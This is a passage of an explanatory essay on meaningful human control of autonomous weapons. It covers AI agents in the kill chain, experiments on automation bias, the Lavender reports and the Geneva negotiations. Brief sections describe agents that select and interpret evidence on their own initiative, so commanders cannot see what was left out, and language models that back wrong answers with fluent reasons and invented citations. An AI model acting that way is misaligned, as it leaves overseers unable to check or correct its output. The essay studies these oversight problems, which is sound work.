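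- People who work with computers tend to rely on quick, automatic thinking, which ignores doubt and missing evidence, and to treat the computer as the expert.
- They can't see how the system reached its recommendation. An operator who knows that a commander is prejudiced may question an order to fire at someone with dark skin, but can't easily tell that a recognition system learned from skewed data.
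- The machine works too fast. In 2010, trading algorithms wiped 600 points off the Dow Jones share index within minutes, and people took years to work out why.

Schwarz warns that soldiers who mostly choose from a machine's recommendations may, over time, lose the ability to make moral decisions about killing. If so, this kind of human control would gradually weaken the judgment it depends on.

The argument is strongest when operators are in a hurry and weaker when a team spends two days deciding whether to bomb one building, because the team then has time to look for evidence the software missed. Schwarz accepts that training and experience might help, but argues that frequent software updates could prevent operators from ever learning how a system behaves.

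The loss of moral skill is a prediction, and Schwarz doesn't cite soldiers whose judgment got worse in this way. Researchers could test for this by comparing officers' unaided decisions before and after a year of working with such a system. Schwarz also mentions that drone operators suffer from post-traumatic stress, which suggests that people who kill through a screen can still be troubled by it. But distress afterwards doesn't show that they judged well beforehand.

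Schwarz doubts that people can have morally adequate control over these weapons, but the article still defends meaningful human control as a legal concept because this concept keeps some human involvement and slows the move towards full autonomy.

### Agents that decide what the commander sees

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, describes a problem that arises even when a person approves every strike. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The problem concerns agents, which are language models that can plan, use tools and act on the results. Armies might use them to combine drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and written reports into one picture of the battlefield. It is unclear how much armies already do this, but in its AI strategy of January 2026, the US military promised to develop agents for tasks ranging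 from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain.

In older systems, programmers decided in advance what should trigger an alert and when the software should consult a person. An agent can decide these things during a task. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander tells an agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. The agent might detect a little blue in three camera feeds and connect it with the hostage's clothes. It might break the task into smaller ones, send another drone for a closer look, and decide whether the evidence is strong enough to report. It might also recall that shade changed a vehicle's apparent colour last time and give that camera's feed less weight. By the time the commander hears which truck it is, the agent has gathered evidence on its own initiative and interpreted it.

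Davidovic proposes, as a minimum test, that human judgment must be a key part of the explanation for the outcome. It isn't enough that the strike couldn't have happened without a person's approval. Suppose a police officer gives a prosecutor evidence against a suspect but leaves out a video that proves an alibi, and the prosecutor charges the innocent suspect. We would explain the mistake by pointing to what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. A commander who approves a target based on evidence an agent has selected is in a similar position to the prosecutor.

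Davidovic argues that designing and testing the agent does not give people meaningful control, because designers' intentions are too remote to explain a particular strike when the agent keeps changing its plans. Davidovic also considers supervising the agent while it works insufficient, because supervisors could keep up only by using another AI system to do the checking.

However, commanders have always depended on other people to select their evidence. An intelligence officer may discard a hundred reports and pass on three. But the officer is a person, so somebody has still judged the evidence. Having analysts examine the original pictures before a strike might therefore be a partial remedy. They could do that for one truck, but probably not for hundreds of targets a day. Davidovic's conclusion therefore seems right for agents that armies adopt for their speed, but less certain for slower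 uses.

Davidovic considers a ban on such agents unrealistic and calls nominal human approval "window dressing". Davidovic recommends relying less on human control where it can't work, and more on testing, on safeguards that a language model can't reinterpret, and on limits to how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome. These changes may make strikes safer, but if premise 1 is about process, they mean giving it up for these decisions.

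### Judging a type and judging a person

The result of Davidovic's test depends on what we want explained. In Zaporizhzhia, human judgment explains why the drone flew to that petrol station, and software explains why it headed for a particular object there. Neither explains why those three people died rather than their neighbours. The same is true of many civilians who die near a target that a person chose, so it doesn't distinguish autonomous weapons from other bombing. A person whom the weapon itself selects is a harder case.

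According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers in a field near Bakhmut in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Whoever launched the drones made a judgment about the field, which applied to those soldiers only because they were in it.

Whether someone has considered the particular person to be killed matters more than the delay between the decision and the death. In Heyns's example of a weapon that enters a building to kill one identified commander, someone might decide hours earlier and still be deciding about him. That decision could go out of date, because he may surrender or pick up a child before the weapon reaches him. Heyns's objection, that nobody has considered the man who is killed, applies to an order to attack any armed man in a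 valley, even if the weapon strikes a second later.

Limits on time and place help keep decisions from going out of date. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes judging control by time, geography and "discernment". The philosopher Susanne Burri suggests that officers should use autonomous weapons only where they can establish beforehand that the killing will be permissible. An officer can come close to establishing this if they know that a stretch of desert will contain only an enemy tank column for the next ten minutes, but in a city, or over several hours, they are mostly guessing.

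A reliable judgment about a type of situation is enough on the outcome reading of premise 1. It is also enough on the answerability reading if the person who made it understood the weapon and accepted responsibility. It isn't enough on the process reading, because it leaves out what distinguishes the person killed from others in the same type of situation. An officer who decided the night before to have every man in the enemy trench in Orwell's story shot would have included the runner, without knowing that he would be holding up his trousers.

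## What human supervisors do in practice

Theories of meaningful control mostly specify what a supervisor should know and be able to do. A supervisor can meet all those conditions, including a working veto, and still approve whatever the machine proposes. Researchers have tested how members of the public, army cadets, bankers and recruiters respond to machine advice. The results bear most directly on the outcome reading of premise 1, because on that reading a supervisor who doesn't reduce errors has no purpose.

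### How review can add errors

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 30 of the wrong ones, but also overturns 45 of the 900 right ones. The number of errors is now

100 − 30 + 45 = 115.

This reviewer corrected nearly a third of the machine's mistakes and left 95% of its correct recommendations alone, but still increased the total number of errors. Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so overturning even a small share of them can add more errors than the reviewer removes. Review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's changes are corrections, and here only 30 of the 75 were.

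A more accurate machine is harder for a reviewer to improve on. If only 20 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer overturns the same proportions of wrong and correct recommendations as before, the reviewer corrects 6 errors but adds 49, so the total rises from 20 to 63. If the machine gets 300 wrong, the same reviewer reduces the errors to 245.

These totals count all errors equally. If every recommendation is to attack someone, the 30 corrections spare 30 people who were not lawful targets, while the 45 new mistakes let 45 enemy fighters go. Someone who thinks killing a civilian is much worse than missing a fighter would keep the reviewer despite the higher number of errors.

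### Why supervisors defer, and why they refuse

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of two accidents involving the Patriot air-defence missile that killed three people in 2003. The missile's automated tracking and its system for recognising friendly aircraft had failed, and the organisation usually relied on the automated settings.

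People also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that when the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Training crews to trust machines less might have prevented the Patriot accidents, but it would not have prevented this shootdown.

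Reliable machines seem to make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 500 correct answers has little reason to check the next one carefully. The reviewer in the earlier calculation might therefore catch fewer than 30% of the errors as the machine improves.

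Time pressure has a similar effect, because a system can produce recommendations faster than people can check them. With the Maven targeting system, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting unit from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. The smaller team leaves far fewer people to notice when something is wrong.

Supervisors may also lose skill, as Schwarz predicts, because people who only review decisions get little practice at making them. This would take months or years, so an experiment as short as Kahn and colleagues', which the cadets finished in about 12 minutes, could not detect it.

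A supervisor may also have nothing to check the recommendation against. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) ask what responsibility people bear when all their information comes through the system they are supervising. Their mathematical model measures how much a person contributes to the outcome, which is roughly how much of the outcome can't be predicted from the machine's behaviour alone. If an operator approves every recommendation, the machine's output predicts the outcome perfectly, so by this measure the operator contributes nothing, whatever their formal authority.

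Douer and Meyer conclude from the model that the human share of influence is often low even when people perform major functions. But an operator who decided by tossing a coin would have a lot of influence, as the model measures it, without using any judgment.

People with little influence can still get the blame. Douer and Meyer describe a "double bind" in which an organisation makes someone responsible for a result without giving them the authority to control it. They also use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An operator who could neither check a recommendation nor refuse it can't give much of a reason for the death, so having somebody to punish does little to satisfy the answerability reading of premise 1.

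### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice in a simple military task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The experiment went like this:

1. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised five times and found out after each attempt whether they were right.
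2. In each of ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
3. In most rounds, an adviser then made a recommendation. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.
4. Participants kept their first answer or changed it.

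They changed their answer 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20% of the time, those in the middle 25% and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do, while people who know more understand its limits. Confidence in their own ability also mattered. After AI advice, people who had got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, while those who had got none right switched over 25% of the time.

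Some of the AI's advice was correct, so these figures show how much people relied on it, not how often they were wrong to do so. People also deferred to human analysts. Among advisers with extensive testing and training, the human analyst persuaded participants more often than the AI did. Some of the apparent bias towards machines may therefore be a readiness to defer to any adviser who seems qualified.

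Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, while the comparison group switched about as often for either.

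This result gives hope that training can produce better supervisors. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI education helped, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they report 1,592 trials for the public, which is close to the number of easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45% is about 1,580). If the count includes rounds where the AI agreed with the participant, many of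 the counted rejections came from people who were already right and had no reason to switch.

### Overriding a biased recommendation

European law relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight does this.

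The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game that tested whether they would repay money. They used the results to train AI models that predicted how well an applicant for a job or a loan would perform. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality, while the "generic" models used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. The researchers told participants with advice which model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

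Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. The warning doesn't seem to have made them more careful, since they were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one.

They didn't follow either model closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following its advice. They departed from the advice partly because they preferred certain types of applicant, and these preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people sometimes overrode the fair model to discriminate according to their own preferences.

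The experiment paid professionals according to how well the applicants they chose had performed, and paid nothing for fairness. Some may have followed the generic model for the money, although an employer's targets could create the same incentive. The study shows that oversight failed to prevent discrimination, but oversight may still have reduced it. People followed the generic model so loosely that they probably discriminated less against women than the model would have alone, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

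Judges and caseworkers also use recommendations selectively. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Stevenson that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their old practice. The drift alone doesn't show whether they noticed things about defendants that the tool missed or simply returned to old habits. The book also describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on the score.

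Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Selten and colleagues, which found that street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal directly with the public, trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. A caseworker who does this will catch the machine's mistakes only where their own opinion is right, and the machine's recommendations will seldom correct their prejudices.

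Language models may be harder to supervise than any of these systems, because they can support a wrong answer with fluent reasons. Horowitz and Kahn mention models that cite nonexistent articles and attribute them to real authors or journals. The programming forum Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT's answers because so many contained subtle errors. A reviewer can discover an invented citation by looking it up, but must first suspect that it might be invented.

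Few experiments have directly tested how people supervise language models. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study cited in *Human, Algorithm, or Both* (2026), found that biased hiring recommendations from language models changed people's decisions. The West Point experiment is recent, but its adviser only labelled aircraft as friendly or hostile and couldn't argue with a cadet who disagreed.

### Lavender and the twenty seconds

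The best-known allegation about supervision in war concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled known militants. At one point it reportedly listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify their account, the officers said the army knew the system was only about 90% accurate.

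Early in the war, the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them. One source in the report, quoted by Longreads (2024), said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check the target was male.

If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. Checking a target's sex would catch women listed by mistake, but not men. Checking each person for twenty seconds would take about 206 hours in total. Spending an hour on each would keep 18 analysts busy full-time for a year. An army at war could probably spare that many if it were willing to attack more slowly.

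The Israeli army (IDF) denies this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence, and says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one.

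These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. People under pressure can break a rule or follow it as a formality. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) finds the accounts partly consistent and asks what vetting took place after the machine had "had a first look". The army's statement leaves out how long analysts spent on each person and how often they rejected a suggestion. Records of both would do more to settle the dispute than another description of the procedure.

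Kahn and colleagues think the reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, they say that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence in an identification that human commanders were willing to accept. If so, people did judge how much error was acceptable for a type of case, but this does not show whether anyone considered the particular man.

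More senior officers may not have been able to catch errors that a weak first check had missed. According to the NZ Herald, a former senior military official said that intelligence reports to the leadership did not indicate whether a finding came from human analysts or from AI, which made it hard to evaluate. An internal audit also found that some systems for processing Arabic misunderstood slang, an error that a commander who saw only the finished report would be unlikely to notice.

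*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the evidence suggests the army used these tools more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) treats Lavender as an example of automation bias. That diagnosis may be wrong even if the officers told the truth. An officer ordered to approve a list quickly might do so without trusting the machine, and training that officer to be more sceptical would achieve little unless the order changed.

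### Conditions that help

Human review sometimes works. *Human, Algorithm, or Both* found that more deliberation made recruiting shortlists fairer, and that people and an algorithm working together produced the fairest ones. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, among people who had done badly during practice, those with the least background in AI used AI advice with around 50% accuracy, compared with nearly 70% for those with a strong background.

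More time helps reviewers only if they have something to check the recommendation against. In the harder rounds of the aircraft experiment, the researchers completely hid one of the features that participants needed, so studying the picture for longer would not have shown whether the adviser was right. In the easier rounds, participants could compare the aircraft with a guide. A reviewer of a target list also needs something to compare it with, such as the original intercepts or a separate source that the software hasn't already processed.

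In the aircraft experiment, people also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An organisation could do the same and record the answers to see how often reviewers changed them after seeing the machine's advice. Answering first probably also encourages independence, though neither aircraft study compared it with showing the advice first. It would be slow, because reviewers would have to repeat the machine's task.

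Reviewers also need authority to refuse. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A junior officer who has to explain every refusal but never an approval is in an even weaker position, even if the official policy is to use independent judgment.

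Finally, people need to find out when they were wrong. The professionals complained that they received no feedback on their decisions or the AI's. In many jobs, feedback is hard to provide. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but never learns whether those it turned away would have. If nobody establishes whether the man killed in an air strike was a fighter, a reviewer could approve hundreds of strikes without learning anything about their accuracy. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. An army could provide such data only if it investigated a reasonable sample of its strikes.

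### Accuracy and moral judgment

No one in these experiments was in danger, and a cadet who misidentified an aircraft lost nothing, whereas the crew of the Vincennes believed they were under attack. Fear might make people stick to the machine's answer or, as on the Vincennes, to their own. The aircraft experiments also measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they missed a threat because no alarm sounded. About half the advice was wrong, and an army would be very unlikely to field such an inaccurate system. If consistently accurate machines make people less watchful, the experiments may understate automation bias in real use.

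Each aircraft was either friendly or hostile, so the researchers could count mistakes. They could not do this for a proportionality decision, because experts don't agree on how much civilian harm is acceptable. If an officer thinks a strike would kill too many people but approves it after seeing that the software rates it as acceptable, the officer may have simply deferred to the software or may have learned something from it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes a similar point about hiring, where a reviewer and a developer may reasonably use different standards of fairness. It is hard to establish that automation bias caused a wrong outcome when people disagree about which outcome is correct.

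Researchers could still measure the machine's influence by giving two groups of officers the same strikes to consider, showing one group a high acceptable number of deaths and the other a low one, and comparing their decisions. A large gap would show that the officers contributed little judgment of their own, even though nobody could say which group had decided correctly.

The experiments also exclude much of what human judgment is supposed to contribute. The professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they added value by assessing an applicant's particular situation, including things that don't appear on a form. But in the experiment they saw only six characteristics of each applicant, nearly all of which the AI had too. A reviewer at the checkpoint might notice that the man with his hands half raised is deaf, but an experiment in which everyone sees the same few facts can't measure how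 often people notice such things. The officer in the Lavender report who had 20 seconds and a name on a list could not have noticed them either.

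## What weapons law requires of people

No treaty expressly requires human judgment before an attack. The law of war gives people duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Precaution means taking every feasible step to check a target and limit civilian harm. Governments disagree about whether an army can fulfil these duties with a machine that reliably does what the law requires, or whether a person must make some of the judgments.

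### Two readings of the existing duties

The main rules on precaution are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It says that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm. The article also requires that an attack be cancelled once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive, but it doesn't specify who has to notice. The diplomats who agreed the text in 1977 had little reason to specify this, because at the time only a person could notice.

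On one reading, these duties imply human judgment in each attack. Someone has to estimate the expected harm and decide whether it would be excessive, so an army that skips this step breaks the law even if its weapon happens to hit only soldiers. On another reading, the law requires only that the results be lawful, however an army achieves them.

Both readings came up at UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva on 1 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), Israel wanted the text under discussion to deal with the legal outcome, not how anyone reaches it. Norway replied that people must still interpret the law and apply it to the facts. It added that Article 57 requires constant care, so people may have to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

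The United States took a position between these two. It accepted that people must make certain judgments in good faith, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning's session, but denied that the law requires a specific finding that each use of a weapon will be lawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that, under existing rules, people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, though not necessarily the weapon itself.

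Turkey objected that human control is not a rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. A rule becomes custom when states follow it consistently and believe the law obliges them to, and Turkey thinks that practice is still forming. Customary law matters here because Turkey, the United States and Israel are not parties to Additional Protocol I. But Turkey's objection doesn't address Norway's argument, which derives the need for judgment from the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. If those rules already require a person to judge, nobody has to show a separate custom.

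The results-based reading works better for distinction than for proportionality, because a close proportionality case may have no agreed result to check. An army that relies on results therefore still needs a person to decide how much harm is acceptable.

If weapons law is read to require human judgment in each attack, it still requires less than many critics of autonomous weapons want, because an officer can judge the expected harm from a whole air raid without considering any particular person who dies in it.

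### The American formula

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires designers to make weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and legal reviews. The directive was still the basis of the US position in May 2026, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point.

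The department deliberately gave "appropriate" no fixed meaning. A system that shoots down drones may need less human input during use than a weapon that circles over a city looking for targets. US diplomats argue that no single threshold could suit both, and that a fixed one would handicap American forces against enemies who ignore it. They also say that commanders, operators and those who approve a weapon remain responsible for its use.

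The "appropriate levels" formula applies to a weapon's design, so a weapon might satisfy it if a commander can choose the area, the time and the kind of target. The Lieber Institute commentary interprets it more strictly, as requiring that commanders and operators be able to understand the system, intervene and override it. That interpretation would rule out a drone with no radio link, but the words "appropriate levels" don't clearly do so.

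The argument for flexibility is good but incomplete. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want the degree of control to vary with the weapon and its surroundings, but they specify a minimum for each situation, whereas the directive leaves the department to decide what is appropriate. The commentary cites the reports of Israeli officers spending 20 seconds on a target, and warns that a flexible standard may become a formality without safeguards such as minimum review procedures.

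The directive is also a policy, which the department can change without asking other states. This also affects companies. In a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon resisted contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on access for "any lawful use". Its resulting agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control. Such a clause may offer little protection if the policy changes, unless the contract specifies the version in force at signing.

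### How "human" moved

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as those that strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one government can block a text. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, but left open whether it would be binding.

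Many states first wanted the phrase "meaningful human control". By December 2025 the working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which it described as necessary to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

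On 1 September the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed "control and human judgment". He said several delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". The United States, Israel, Britain, Japan and South Korea supported the change. The Americans said that the group had never agreed on "human control" and that weapons had contained automated controls for decades. Israel thought the old phrase suggested that someone had to control the weapon throughout its operation.

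Britain, which gave the fullest explanation, argued that human control is only part of what keeps an attack lawful, because armies also build limits into weapons and restrict where and how soldiers use them. On this view, people must make the legal judgments, and the controls must put those judgments into effect. For example, a software boundary that keeps a drone out of a town counts as a control, even though no one operates it during the flight.

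Human Rights Watch strongly recommended linking "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but its statement did not explain why. Portugal and Pakistan wanted the same thing and gave reasons. Portugal feared that governments could read the new phrase as allowing control without a person in the loop. Pakistan said that people always set the limits on area, time and targets, so leaving out "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself. Pakistan also wanted "judgment" to come first, because people must work out what the law requires before they can make a weapon comply.

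The sentence that followed mattered more than the order of the words. In it, the chair proposed that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with the law of war. Ireland wanted to add that people must remain able to act on their judgment throughout the system's operation. Israel wanted to require only that the use of the weapon comply with the law.

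Suppose a commander sends a drone with no radio link to attack tanks in a valley over the next six hours. The commander has good reason to think no civilians are there. In the fifth hour, a group of refugees stops beside a tank.

- Under Israel's wording, the question is whether the drone attacks unlawfully. If it recognises the refugees and holds fire, the commander has met the requirement.
- Under the chair's wording, the commander might meet the requirement before launch, because the anticipated effects were lawful. Pakistan objected that this determination could replace control over what the drone then did.
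- Under Ireland's wording, the commander fails the requirement even if the drone holds fire, because nobody could have called off the attack.

Singapore objected that Ireland's version would be impossible to apply in air defence, where an incoming missile may leave only seconds to react. Norway answered that a person needs the ability to act only when the law requires a new judgment. That answer works for a defence system that fires for half a minute over empty sea, since the facts are unlikely to change. It works much less well for a drone left over a valley for six hours, which is the kind of use Ireland was worried about.

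Pakistan also explained why "care" is a poor substitute for control. A commander can act carefully before launch and still be unable to stop the weapon afterwards. Care is enough if the aim is only a conscientious decision, but protection against a change on the ground also requires the ability to stop the weapon.

### What the measures ask for

The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026 and in fact in the early hours of the next day. It kept "control and human judgment" and attached practical measures. In the draft that states discussed during the final week, there were four main ones:

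- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and people assess whether its effects will be lawful.
- People limit those effects, for instance by restricting the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of the operation.
- The system can't significantly change its mission parameters unless a person authorises the change.
- People can deactivate the weapon, or it can disable or destroy itself.

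Earlier drafts had been stricter. The December version would have confined the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and would have listed the number of engagements among the possible limits. In the last week, the chair proposed removing this limit from the list. Norway wanted to keep it because it brings a person back into the decision. If a drone may attack three targets before it needs new permission, someone must reconsider before the fourth. Turkey supported the removal, arguing that commanders can't always set a useful number in advance when several systems work together.

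States also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The United States would have preferred a longer list for states to choose from, and South Korea and Israel saw the measures as examples. The ICRC considered all of them necessary and already very general, since they set no maximum area or time. Norway called the chair's introductory wording "quite clever" because it described the measures as neither mandatory nor optional. Such wording makes agreement easier, but it also lets two governments endorse the same list and do quite different things.

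States also removed safeguards from the report before adopting it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). These were the references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons, and the requirements that systems be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on the changes. It still welcomed the report as affirming the need for "human control and judgment", although the phrase that states had disputed put "human" only before "judgment".

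Whether any of this applies to a particular weapon depends on who chose the target. Under the report's description, a system is not a lethal autonomous weapon if people have determined the specific target or group of targets. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that a group means something like a particular formation that the people planning the attack have identified. A category doesn't count if the system selects the targets within it. So an operator who fires several missiles at a line of tanks has probably not used an autonomous weapon, but an operator who sends a missile to find tanks inside a "kill box" probably has.

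### Turkey's reading

Before the report's adoption, Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" sets no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and doesn't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Under Turkey's interpretation, a weapon may navigate and protect itself without further human approval, as long as it stays within parameters a person has authorised.

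Hardly anyone disputes the point about constant control. Ireland and Norway included it in their own proposals, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots also accepted it. The claim that the phrase adds no new standard is more contentious. It is correct in that the experts had no power to make law, and France and Portugal reminded the others that they were not negotiating a treaty. But existing law could still require human judgment. Turkey's statement does not settle whether it does, and Norway can accept the same report while believing that existing rules already require it.

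Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding agreement. Others had supported the report because they wanted such an agreement. Austria said that the report fell well below expectations but should now become the basis for negotiations, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also welcomed the report but denied that these weapons need additional restrictions. It called human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to choose the form of that control.

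### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty that goes further than existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning the development and use of autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or touch can trigger. The ban would also cover weapons whose target profile represents people. An autonomous gun at the checkpoint that fires at human shapes would therefore be illegal, even if tests showed that it rarely made a mistake.

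The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that governments might use them in policing, where the law allows force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

These arguments are mostly about results. Better recognition of surrender would weaken the first but not the others, since a weapon that works well may be more attractive to an abusive police force. States could control the sale of such weapons and leave armies free to use good ones, but a ban on the whole type may be easier to enforce than a rule about who may have it, because small armed drones are easy to copy and move.

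The ICRC would also limit other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops and lose that status when they get off. A weapon trained to recognise the bus may attack it after the troops have left, whereas a tank is much less likely to become a civilian object before the strike. The limit would reduce the need for judgment because the status of these targets seldom changes.

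Banning autonomous weapons from targeting people doesn't remove the need for human judgment altogether. Somebody must still consider whether attacking a tank parked beside a school would be proportionate, and whether its crew is trying to surrender. The ban is also inconsistent for anyone who objects to machines killing people, because an autonomous weapon could not target a soldier on foot but could target a tank and kill the four soldiers inside.

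### Which premises the rules need

The legal proposals rely on different parts of the argument for human judgment:

| Rule or proposal | Reading of premise 1 | Assumption about machines |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's wording on lawful results | Outcome | They can produce lawful results |
| Directive 3000.09 | Outcome and answerability | How much they can do varies with the task |
| Ireland's and Norway's wording | Outcome and answerability | They may not respond properly when facts change |
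| December draft's statement that responsibility can't pass to machines | Answerability | They can't bear legal duties |
| ICRC ban on targeting people | Mainly outcome | They pose too great a risk in realistic combat |

None of these rules relies on premise 2, that judgment depends on emotion. A commander who feels nothing could comply with all of them, and an autonomous weapon that had emotions would not be exempt from them. General Comment No. 36, by contrast, refers to compassion. The reference to ethical considerations had left some room for such concerns, but states cut it from the report.

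The rules also do not depend on the permanent version of premise 3. The ICRC's ban would stay in force if machines improved, but a state can support it because of the risks machines pose now. A government can therefore accept the case for regulation without taking a position on whether machines will ever feel, which makes that case stronger than the argument about emotion.

These texts give much less support to the process reading of premise 1. Even Ireland's wording would let a person judge the effects of an attack without considering the individual whom the weapon selects. The ICRC's proposed ban would stop machines from selecting people directly, which is much of what critics concerned with dignity want, but the ICRC's main argument for it is the harm such weapons would do.

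### The November decision

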